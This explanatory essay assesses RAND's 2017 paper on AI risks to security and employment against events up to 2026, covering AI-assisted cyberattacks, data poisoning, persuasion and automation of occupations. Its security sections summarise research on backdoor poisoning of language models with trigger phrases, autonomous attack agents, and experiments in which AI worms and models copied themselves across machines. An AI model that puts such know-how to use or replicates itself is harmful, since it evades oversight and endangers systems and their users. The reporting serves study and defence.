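# RAND's 2017 paper "The Risks of Artificial Intelligence to Security and the Future of Work"

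## What the 2017 paper said and how it was made

*The Risks of Artificial Intelligence to Security and the Future of Work* is a short policy paper by two engineers, Osonde Osoba and William Welser IV. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica, California, published it on 6 December 2017 as a Perspective, RAND's format for expert comment on a current policy question. Osoba and Welser asked how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect national and domestic security and paid work. They warned of smarter malware, corrupted data, automated influence campaigns and biased decisions. They also proposed a way to judge which occupations machines could take over, and closed with four recommendations for policymakers. The paper also exists in Arabic as *مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي على الأمن ومستقبل العمل*.

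Welser came to RAND after eight years as a United States Air Force officer. He stayed for a decade and ran the Engineering and Applied Sciences Department, which had a research staff of 350, according to *Merging Human Insight With Technological Foresight* (2018). In that announcement, published three months after the paper came out, the consulting firm ReD Associates introduced him as a new partner. He later co-founded a startup, Lotic.ai, according to The CEO Magazine's *William Welser IV*. Osoba worked at RAND on machine learning and policy and taught at its graduate school, according to *Dr. Osonde Osoba*, a biography from the XPRIZE foundation. In a TechCrunch commentary, *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Accountable to Humans* (2018), Osoba recalled trying to build an AI system as a teenager in Nigeria, hoping for a purely logical intelligence free of human error. Eighteen years later,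 Osoba concluded, as a criticism, that "we are creating intelligence in our own image".

The phrase echoes the title of *An Intelligence in Our Image*, a longer report that Osoba and Welser had published earlier in 2017. The report disputed the belief that a decision is objective because a computer made it. Osoba and Welser argued that an algorithm can treat like cases alike and still be consistently unfair. They gave the example of a city that tried to find potholes using data from residents' smartphones. Poorer residents were less likely to own a smartphone, so the system would have overlooked their streets. They also pointed out that a program that learns from data can go wrong in two ways. Its code may contain a mistake, or it may learn the wrong behavior even though the code is perfect. Designers tend to check the code, while everyone else cares about the behavior. In an interview for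 Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Osoba added that AI researchers had long dismissed bias as no concern of engineers.

The 2017 paper took two ideas from this bias report. A "data diet vulnerability" is a learning system's weakness to whatever is in the data it learns from, including anything an enemy has put there. Automation bias is the human tendency to trust a machine's output more than its error rate warrants. The advisory board of RAND's Center for Global Risk and Security paid for the bias report, with some money from RAND's client fees, and the authors wrote it for officials in fields such as criminal justice, public works and welfare. The 2017 paper extended the inquiry to other sectors, for much the same readers. Its questions were where society's weak points are, how people can find and correct the error when an automated decision goes wrong, and what sort of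 regulation would work.

One of Osoba and Welser's worries was that law changes slowly. They cited privacy, where cheap data collection had advanced faster than accepted norms, and patents, where a system designed for physical inventions had to handle algorithms such as the one that ranks Google's search results. They also thought AI could disrupt employment. They regarded AI as automation that could also learn and adapt, so old fears about machines and jobs applied to it too.

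Dan Kummer's short notice of the paper, *The Risks of AI to Security and the Future of Work* (2017), appeared on the Lifeboat Foundation's website four days after publication. The paper drew little other recorded comment.

### The panel and its exercises

Osoba and Welser wanted to get past the hype about AI, so they asked people who mostly did not work on it. They gathered RAND colleagues from economics, psychology, political science, engineering, mathematics, neuroscience, anthropology and design, looked for a mix of gender, ethnicity and race, and deliberately kept deep technical knowledge of AI from dominating the group. They hoped to gain insights from neighboring subjects.

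The work began with a structured brainstorm. Participants thought alone, then talked in small groups, then debated all together. Their first task was to describe AI in under five words. An illustrator, Sophia Liang, drew the results, and her picture includes speed, automation, thinking, self-learning and sentience. The group reduced these ideas to a working definition of AI as an autonomous, non-biological learning system.

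Next the participants listed near-term and distant uses of AI that could affect individuals or society. The drawing includes driverless cars, disease tracking, smart cities, robot guards, judges, lawyers and the question of whether AI can be creative in art. The group thought decisionmaking and security were especially likely to change. After discussing the opportunities and risks, they added subjects they had neglected, such as governance, dispute resolution and the media.

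The panel then did a futures exercise, in which a group picks two large uncertainties and gives each two possible outcomes, producing a two-by-two grid of four futures. The panel split into four subgroups, and each imagined one of the futures. Their futures differed, but all four subgroups named the same areas of application: security, employment, decisionmaking and health. Osoba and Welser took this agreement as a sign that the four areas were beyond dispute. They reviewed existing research on security and employment, which they judged more pressing for governments and the public. For national security, they also brought in a smaller team of colleagues who knew political science and defense analysis.

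The panel chose the topics, but most of the particular warnings came later, from the smaller team and from the literature. Agreement across four different futures suggests that a topic matters whichever one occurs, but this evidence is limited because the subgroups were not independent. Their members had just spent a session together drawing up a common list, on which decisionmaking and security were already prominent. The four areas are also very broad, and it is hard to think of a major technology since the steam engine that did not affect security, work and health.

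Osoba and Welser were not quite consistent about the paper's scope. They write that they do not explore dispute mediation, advanced surveillance or cybersecurity, which the security team picked out as areas that AI could transform. But shortly afterwards they call cybersecurity an especially fertile field for AI's vulnerabilities and spend several paragraphs on malware and deceived surveillance systems. Their discussion of domestic security also opens with government surveillance of civilians. Presumably they meant that they would not cover these subjects in full.

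### Four themes

The authors drew four policy themes from looking at security and work together. The first is that AI lets people and institutions pay attention to more, most clearly in surveillance, where software can watch far more people than officers can. The second is that reliance on AI weakens resilience, the ability to cope when something fails. In the bias report, the authors had already cited the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse of share prices, as evidence of how exposed such reliance can leave people. The third is that AI may disrupt the economy and society quickly. The fourth is that AI has geopolitical effects, so governments have to consider it in foreign as well as domestic policy.

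These are sensible guides to where trouble might arise, but they are loose predictions. "Fast" has no number attached, and almost any change in relations between states that involves AI would count as a geopolitical effect. The specific warnings about malware, courts and jobs give a reader much more to check.

### Forecasts with and without numbers

Osoba and Welser describe the panel's work as essentially an exercise in foresight, and they concede that its scenarios were not all equally likely or equally important. They also admit that forecasts of which jobs machines will take have been poor. As an example, they cite the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who doubted in 2004 that computers could drive cars in traffic. Six years later, Google was testing self-driving cars on Californian roads.

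Osoba and Welser contrasted the 2004 forecast with a 1966 RAND report by the computer scientist Paul Armer, which they thought had aged better. (The Computer History Museum's catalog dates its copy of Armer's *Computer aspects of technological change, automation, and economic progress* to September 1965.) The contrast shows that good forecasts are possible, but not how a reader in 1966 or 2004 could have told a good forecast from a bad one, which is what a policymaker needs to know. Their own answer was to ask how varied a job's tasks are and how quickly the worker must act, rather than to list occupations that would disappear.

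The 2017 paper does not say how likely any of its expectations was, or by when it should come true. It also does not record how far the panelists disagreed or how many people took part. By contrast, Hoehn, Parasiliti and colleagues (2018), in *Discontinuities and Distractions*, report nineteen participants for a RAND workshop on long-term security held three months before the 2017 paper came out. RAND could have used the Delphi method, which its researchers developed in the 1950s, to show the disagreement. In this method, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, so that the remaining disagreement becomes visible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of AI risks with 272 experts from many countries.

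The 2017 panel gave no numbers, so nobody can score its members' views against what happened. Such scoring is possible for a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's own review of the field (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The survey asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. Because the question has a deadline and the answers are numbers, anyone can compare the two groups' accuracy once the outcome is known.

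Numerical forecasts also have problems, though. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, a 69-year gap between the answers to two closely related questions. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should use forecasts mainly as scenarios to prepare for, much as defense planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on its probability.

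On that view, the lack of probabilities in the 2017 paper is no great fault, but the lack of signposts is harder to excuse. Sarma and colleagues want plans to include signposts, which are observable events that would force a rethink, such as AI systems finishing software projects of several weeks on their own. Osoba and Welser's panel produced nothing comparable, so a reader in 2019 or 2022 had no agreed way to tell whether the risks in the paper were getting closer. RAND now has a Forecasting Initiative among its research centers.

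### Language models and AI agents

The AI that Osoba and Welser knew differed from the AI of 2026. Their bias report describes the automated systems then in use as narrow, each having learned a bounded task such as recognizing speech or images. The design that changed this was the transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017 as a method for machine translation, six months before the RAND paper appeared.

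A transformer breaks text into small pieces and computes how relevant each piece is to the others. It can process many pieces at once, which makes training on very large amounts of text practical. During training, the system repeatedly predicts the next piece, compares its prediction with the real text and adjusts itself. After further training to follow instructions, the resulting language model produces text or computer code on request.

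An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task with many steps. It chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. Jackson (2026) stresses in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that such systems act on their own and so might assist people or replace them. Three language models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote most of the prose in RAND's own review by Sarma and colleagues, who had to remove faulty citations, including some to papers that did not exist.

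In the 2017 paper, Osoba and Welser used "artificial agent" broadly, to mean any device or decision aid that relies on automated, data-driven or learning procedures, from a Roomba vacuum cleaner to Watson, IBM's question-answering system. Language models easily fit this definition, so the paper's warnings can extend to machines that did not exist in 2017. But because the definition also covers a simple traffic camera, a warning about "artificial agents" is easy to fulfill.

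### Three questions for each expectation

A prediction with no deadline can never quite be proven wrong, but asking three questions about each expectation still allows a fair test over the nine years to December 2026.

Whether a prediction in the RAND paper came true depends on what counts as happening. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability first existing, its spread into ordinary use, and its measurable effects on society. These can be far apart. Productivity gains from electricity took two to four decades to show across American manufacturing after factories first adopted it. An effect on jobs that is missing in 2026 may therefore still come, whereas a kind of cyberattack needs to succeed only once to prove that it is possible. Some of the RAND paper needs no test because it described what was already happening. For example, its authors note that the use of artificial agents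 in domestic security was already common in 2017.

Osoba and Welser usually gave a mechanism along with a warning, so we can check whether the harm happened the way they described. If it happened differently, the warning was still useful, but their reasoning deserves less credit, and a defense designed around the expected mechanism might have failed.

A long enough list of broad dangers is bound to include some that come true, so counting only the dangers the paper listed would make it look more accurate than it was. Its omissions show how well the authors understood where the technology was going. The panel deliberately included few AI specialists, so the method was likely to be weakest at anticipating those missing dangers.

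## Cyberattacks, poisoned data and influence campaigns

Osoba and Welser's most specific technical guess was about malware, software written to do harm on someone else's computer, and it drew on two famous cases. Stuxnet, discovered by security researchers in 2010, was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It spread widely but did damage only where it found the industrial controllers that ran Iran's uranium centrifuges. Mirai appeared in 2016 and took over internet-connected cameras and routers that still had their factory passwords. Its operators used these devices as a botnet, a large group of hijacked machines controlled together, to flood websites with traffic until the sites failed. Neither program learned anything, since Stuxnet's makers had studied their target in advance and Mirai tried a list of common passwords.

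Osoba and Welser expected later malware to be smarter, but noted that malware needs to be small and hard to detect, which limits how much intelligence it can carry. They guessed that attackers might overcome this limit with swarms of simple programs that act together, or with an AI distributed over many machines.

For some years, it seemed reasonable to doubt that machine learning would soon change most cyberattacks. In November 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Automating Cyber Attacks*, in which Ben Buchanan and colleagues shared this doubt because hackers already had automated tools that worked well. They expected machine learning to help with some tasks, though, such as writing deceptive emails to chosen victims.

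### How attackers got around the size limit

By 2025 Russian hackers had avoided the problem of hiding a large AI model on a victim's computer by using one hosted elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* describes PromptSteal, a data-stealing program that Google's analysts attributed to the Russian group APT28. PromptSteal sends a request over the internet to a language model on Hugging Face, a public site for hosting models. The model writes a one-line command, which PromptSteal runs on the victim's computer to collect files. The model has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a system adjusts as it learns, and would take up tens of gigabytes, too much to hide on an ordinary office computer.

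This arrangement is risky for the attacker because the company that hosts the model can cut off the account, and defenders may notice the traffic. QuietVault, another program in Google's November 2025 report, avoids some of this risk by using AI tools that the victim has already installed. Criminals also steal access to AI services. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that some companies faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day after intruders used their cloud accounts to run AI systems.

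In these cases AI helped with one part of an attack. A year later, Google reported a system that carried out an entire attack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes the system, which Google's analysts called exploit_agent. Its AI agents compare widely used software before and after an update to identify the flaw the update repairs, then write and launch an attack without human direction at any stage. Stolen data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google had previously described attackers using AI mainly to speed up work that people still directed. It did not disclose how many organizations exploit_agent had broken into.

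Osoba and Welser were right that attackers would find a way around the limit, and loosely right that the intelligence would be spread over more than one machine. But the attackers did not need a swarm. They put a large model on a server and had it send out small, ordinary attacks.

### Intelligent worms in the laboratory

The closest match to the 2017 guess is an experimental worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The worm installs a freely available language model on captured computers that have powerful graphics processors. Smaller captured devices, which can't run the model, send their queries to those computers. A conventional worm has a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop it by fixing a few flaws, whereas this one devises an attack for each machine it reaches and tries another if the first fails.

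The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run unattended for a week each time. On average it gained control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20. It also read published advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. But the researchers had given every machine a common weakness, so the success rate does not apply to a well-maintained network. They also gave the worm no means of concealment, to limit the danger of misuse, so the experiment did not test whether such a worm could stay hidden.

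A worm of this design still needs some captured machines with expensive processors. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, tested whether cheap devices would be enough. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that researchers in one test split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly. This is almost exactly what the 2017 paper means by distributed AI.

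Spreading a model is harder than running one. In a separate simulation with eight machines, a larger model, GLM-5.2, copied itself to all eight in four of five trials. Small models completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimated from past improvement that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They also expected this kind of worm to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling over days, and to be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off.

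Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software started the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These are fair objections to calling the danger imminent. They matter less to whether the size limit is fundamental, and the television boxes suggest that it is not. As of early December 2026, no worm or botnet that carries its own language model is publicly known outside research.

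### Old flaws, exploited faster

Most real attacks are more ordinary. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had forecast that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws and so increase attacks on systems without the latest security updates.

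The forecast came true before its deadline. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that AI agents broke into four of the first five Swiss organizations confirmed as targets. Two of the four ran critical infrastructure, but the attacks caused no major disruptions. Italy's national response team saw agents break into many systems within a few hours. The NCSC itself reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The British cases involved well-known weaknesses, such as missing passwords and login details that programmers had left in shared code.

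In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first case in which its analysts believed criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. The attackers' code contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the AI model had made up. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws under attack in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025, but that count covers all attackers and does not show how many used AI. The new AI tools also fail often. After the makers of PHP, a programming language common on websites, repaired two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attacks on them appeared within days, and most did not work.

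Osoba and Welser asked how much intelligence an attacker could fit inside a program. The larger change by 2026 was that attackers could find a way in faster than many organizations could install updates. Readers of the 2017 paper who prepared for small, clever programs would have done better to speed up routine software fixes.

### Poisoned data

The paper's second warning was about data diet vulnerability in surveillance. Suppose a government uses a learning system to pick out suspicious activity in surveillance footage. An enemy who can influence the system's data might teach it to overlook certain people or vehicles. The government would go on trusting a system that now protected the enemy, which Osoba and Welser called an "unwitting automated double agent". Automation bias would make the staff less likely to notice the problem.

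The basic mechanism of data poisoning was already known. In August 2017, researchers at New York University published *BadNets*, in which they trained a system to recognize road signs but planted altered examples in its training data. The system read ordinary signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed limit sign. Normal testing would miss such a backdoor because the fault appears only when the trigger is present.

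Nobody knew how much data an attacker would need to plant to poison a system that learns from a large part of the internet. Many researchers had assumed that it would be a percentage of the total, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which tested this assumption. The team trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionately more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

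Poisoning worked reliably at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up only about 0.00016 percent of its training text. An attacker who can publish a few hundred web pages can therefore target a much larger model than people had supposed.

The study's largest model was far smaller than the leading models of 2025, and producing gibberish is only a nuisance. To act as a double agent, a model would have to learn subtler behavior, which later training might remove. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data, whereas the researchers could put them there themselves.

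The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages, may be a real attempt at this. The sites publish enormous quantities of material but have very few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that they are aimed at AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, but NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways, one of which imitated a user trying to obtain false material.

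Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported a much lower figure in *LLM grooming or data voids?*, which the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review published in August 2025. Across four chatbots, about 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. Most of these references were in answers about obscure claims that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had referred to Pravda sites because few other sources were available, and that this was poor evidence of successful manipulation.

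Their explanation seems the better one for most of the answers they saw. Many chatbots search the web before they reply, so a link to a Pravda page shows that the chatbot retrieved the page for that reply, not that the page influenced its training. The network may still have affected training, but outsiders can hardly check this without access to the companies' data. A flood of articles on a subject that nobody else covers can also mislead readers, whatever its makers intended.

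No poisoned surveillance system is publicly known as of December 2026. That is weak evidence that none exists, since the owner of one might not know it was poisoned and would have good reason to keep quiet after finding out. A surveillance system that learns from private footage is also harder for attackers to reach than a chatbot. In the May 2026 report, Google's analysts described criminals who instead tampered with the software components that AI systems depend on, then tried to move from there into the victims' wider networks. The 2017 paper concentrated on what a system learns and gave little warning about the software around it.

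### Influence campaigns

Osoba and Welser also expected artificial agents to be used to influence public opinion. The agents would tailor messages to particular people and connect isolated, like-minded groups for political ends. This argument relied on the idea of a filter bubble, in which software shows people mostly what they already agree with.

A large experiment supports the general worry about persuasion but not the emphasis on targeting. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss politics with 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement with a statement on the issue. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and the best instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the argument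 to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and they also got more of the facts wrong. This suggests that a campaign would change more minds by giving everyone the same large set of claims than by studying each voter.

However, the participants were in a paid study and sat through a conversation about politics. Most voters do not have to do that, and the experiment cannot show how many would.

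Foreign governments use AI for propaganda. Google's analysts found operators linked to Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia using it to produce political satire and other material, some of it for printed posters. A pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, appears to have imitated the voices of real journalists in false videos. But as of May 2026 the analysts had not found that Google's model, Gemini, gave any such campaign a breakthrough capability. In November they again reported state-backed groups using AI, this time to create fake identities and political content. Cheaper production helps propagandists, but it doesn't by itself bring them an audience.

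American voters received much more AI material from American campaigns. Nieman Lab, citing the journalism institute Poynter, reported in November 2026 that $187 million went into promoting AI-generated advertisements in the midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced about 90 percent of the advertisements. Some used AI only to replace stock footage, while others made an opponent appear to say invented words. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and Fortune reported that more than 70 percent of them did not disclose it. The spending is not evidence that the advertisements changed any votes, but it shows that an account of AI and influence centered on hostile agents leaves out the people with the largest budgets and a legal right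 to advertise.

The paper's expectation about AI agents connecting like-minded people is harder to judge. Russian staff had already done this without AI in 2016, when they used Facebook groups to bring real Americans to rallies. There is little public evidence that AI agents have since done it on a large scale. However, researchers have tested the filter bubble directly several times.

Brendan Nyhan and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook around the 2020 US election and published it in 2023 as *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months they cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for a group drawn from more than 23,000 users. People in this group saw more varied views and less uncivil language, but their political attitudes, dislike of the other side and belief in false claims did not measurably change. Like-minded content was common,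 as the bubble theory says, but cutting some of it did not have the effect the theory would suggest.

Other changes to the feed did affect users' political attitudes. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that moved posts hostile to political opponents up or down the feeds of about 1,250 users. After ten days, users who saw less hostility felt warmer toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues had nearly 5,000 American users spend seven weeks in 2023 with either a chronological feed or one ranked by X's software. Switching to the ranked feed moved some political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no comparable effect, apparently because users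 had started following conservative activists while it was on and kept following them afterwards.

That last result comes closest to what Osoba and Welser had in mind, since software connected people with political activists and the connection lasted. But it came from a platform's ordinary ranking of posts, not from an agent deployed to organize them. These experiments also changed the feeds of only a few users while everyone around them kept their usual feeds, so they cannot show what would happen if a whole country's feeds changed at once.

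## Which jobs AI can take over

Osoba and Welser started from two estimates of how much work machines could take over. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. In 2016, three economists writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the figure at 9 percent of jobs across 21 member countries.

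Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model to reproduce these labels from official descriptions of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each occupation needs. The model gave a probability of automation for 702 occupations. They counted everyone in an occupation as at high risk if its probability was 70 percent or more. They estimated what would be technically possible in "perhaps a decade or two", not how many people would lose their jobs.

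The OECD economists, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, kept the 70 percent cutoff but used a survey of what individual workers do. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability, but about three-quarters of these clerks worked in teams or face to face with other people. Tasks like these lowered the estimated risk for many workers. Both teams counted only workers above the cutoff, so a moderate reduction in risk could remove many people from the total. In 2018, another OECD study put 14 percent of jobs above the cutoff and a further 32 percent at a risk of between 50 and 70 percent.

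American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* uses the economist James Bessen's account of cash machines to illustrate the case for looking at tasks. Cash machines cut the number of tellers at an average urban bank branch from about 21 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers overall. Teller jobs fell later, as customers moved to online banking. Osoba and Welser thought the task-based method was probably more accurate.

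Frey and Osborne's two-decade window runs until 2033, but *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) made an early check by comparing American employment in 2019 and 2024 for 70 of their occupations. On average, employment fell by 3 percent in the high-risk occupations and 6 percent in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in the low-risk ones. Employment of telemarketers, a high-risk occupation, fell by 51 percent. But the high-risk average weights every occupation equally and includes a 131 percent rise among fashion and other models. Without models, the average fall would be about 6 percent.

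So the ranking has some value, although the pandemic also affected these years. Broady and colleagues chose the 70 occupations from the jobs where Microsoft's Copilot assistant was most or least useful, so they are not a representative sample. Their results give no evidence that nearly half of American jobs were close to disappearing.

### Chaos and response time

Osoba and Welser blamed some failed job forecasts on Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. People assume that tasks they find mentally demanding, such as chess, are hard for machines, and they underestimate how hard it is for machines to do things people do without effort, such as seeing or walking. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising flood. Chess was on the lower hills, while social interaction and hand-eye coordination were on the peaks.

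To judge which occupations AI could take over, Osoba and Welser adapted a 2013 RAND study of how people handle surprises at work. Their first measure is chaos, which depends on how many different tasks or situations a worker must handle, how complex they are and how often the worker must switch between them. They gave firefighting, politics and surgery as examples of high chaos. The second measure is response time, or how quickly the worker must typically act. The two measures form a grid, with one example occupation in each box.

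| | Long response time (days or weeks) | Short response time (seconds or minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| **High chaos** | Legal professional | Teacher |
| **Low chaos** | Accountant | Assembler |

Osoba and Welser expected the accountant's box to be the easiest to automate with AI, because a system has few kinds of task to learn and deciding when to switch between them is fairly simple. The teacher's box is the hardest, because the system must handle many tasks in an unpredictable order with almost no time to plan. Factories had already automated much of the assembler's box with robots that follow fixed programs. Osoba and Welser were least sure about the legal professional's box. Many jobs there depend on unwritten social rules, and they did not know whether a smarter AI could make such subtle decisions, even without time pressure.

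The grid's results are similar to those of Frey and Osborne, who put the chance of automation at 94 percent for accountants, 97 percent for team assemblers, about 4 percent for lawyers and below 1 percent for elementary school teachers. The grid's advantage is that it includes reasons, which researchers can test against later evidence.

The grid was right about the tasks, as accountants now use AI for much of their routine work. In a 2025 study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, accountants who used AI reported serving 55 percent more clients a week than those who didn't, though those who chose to use it may have differed in other ways. Yet the number of accountants and auditors in the United States rose from about 1.3 million in 2019 to more than 1.4 million in 2024.

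The closest figures to assembly in Broady and colleagues' data are for other factory jobs. Employment fell by 45 percent among production workers' helpers and by 26 percent among machine feeders, but hardly changed among tire builders. Trade and the pandemic also affect factories, so AI may not be the cause.

AI has moved into legal work faster than Osoba and Welser's doubts suggested. OpenAI's GDPval test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers and accountants, and experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. Subijano, who collects such results on a personal website, reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9 percent of comparisons in December 2025. But each task comes with the necessary documents and clear instructions on what to do, which removes much of what Osoba and Welser meant by chaos.

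Teaching fits the grid better. In a Harvard experiment published in 2025, 194 physics students learned more from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class on the same material. There is no comparable evidence of an AI running a classroom, where a teacher handles thirty students, some of whom do not want to learn, rather than one who does. Broady and colleagues also report a University of Geneva study in which language models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 percent for people. AI has therefore acquired some of the social skills that Moravec ranked among the hardest for machines, at least in writing.

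### Programmers, call centers and cars

Software development belongs near legal work on the grid, with varied problems and deadlines of days or weeks. Frey and Osborne estimated only about a 4 percent chance that application developers' jobs would be automated. By late 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Broady and colleagues cite Spotify's announcement that most of its developers no longer need to write code and mainly review what AI produces.

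A better explanation than either measure on the grid is Osoba and Welser's remark, elsewhere in the 2017 paper, that AI does best where its performance is easy to judge. A programmer can run code against a set of tests, so a company can train an AI system on millions of attempts and an agent can find many of its own mistakes. A legal strategy is much harder to test. The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, groups coding with accounting among the skills that could change most by 2030, and expects negotiation and coaching to change least. If Osoba and Welser had made ease of checking a third measure, their framework would have been more accurate about software.

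Language models can answer written customer questions quickly, which is an advantage in customer service, even though the need for answers within seconds or minutes should make this work harder to automate than accounting. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support workers in which AI assistance raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced workers gained most. In Broady and colleagues' data, employment of American customer service representatives fell by a modest 7 percent between 2019 and 2024, and the decline started before these tools were common.

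Driving combines short response times with great variety on the road, so it should be among the hardest jobs to automate. Automating it took many years and a great deal of money, but in November 2026 Fortune reported that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. That month, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo's cars could react quickly in ordinary traffic but still had trouble with rare situations, so chaos was again a better guide than response time to what is hard to automate.

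### Long deadlines and long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures time in a way that seems to contradict the grid. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the tasks to an AI agent. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) they fitted a curve to the agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's "time horizon" and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50 percent chance of success. If β is 1, it has a 20 percent chance of completing a task four times as long as its horizon. The best agent in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

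METR found that longer tasks are harder for AI, whereas Osoba and Welser thought that long response times make work easier to automate. Both can be true, because response time is how long a worker can wait before acting, while METR measures how much work a task contains. For example, an accountant may have a week to answer a question that takes 20 minutes.

However, a deadline is often long because the work takes a long time. A lawyer who has a month to prepare a case may need most of it. Osoba and Welser thought long, uninterrupted periods on one task would help a machine because it would switch tasks less. But a long task also gives it more chances to make mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it has a 37 percent chance of getting all of 100 steps right.

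This happened even in the accountant's box, where the work involves little chaos and no hurry. In 2025 the software company Penrose had language models keep a real company's books for a year, month by month. The best models were more than 95 percent accurate at first, but they carried small errors forward, and by the end of the year their accuracy was below 85 percent. The length of the work caused the trouble, though newer models do better on long tasks.

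METR's results support the other half of the grid. The researchers also scored tasks for "messiness", such as unclear goals or changing conditions, and agents did worse on messier tasks even after accounting for task length. But *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) found that people give agents more varied work than they give a search tool. The same users were more likely to ask an agent for several connected tasks at once, or for work outside their own occupation. Such work is somewhat chaotic, though a user who types out the request has again put some of it in order.

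### The cost of a mistake

Chaos and response time don't measure the consequences of a machine's mistakes. Avoiding a bad film recommendation may take as much skill as catching a tumor, but a missed tumor can kill someone. The grid also leaves out professional licenses and who pays for the damage. Osoba and Welser discussed responsibility for automated decisions elsewhere, but they did not include it in their method for judging jobs.

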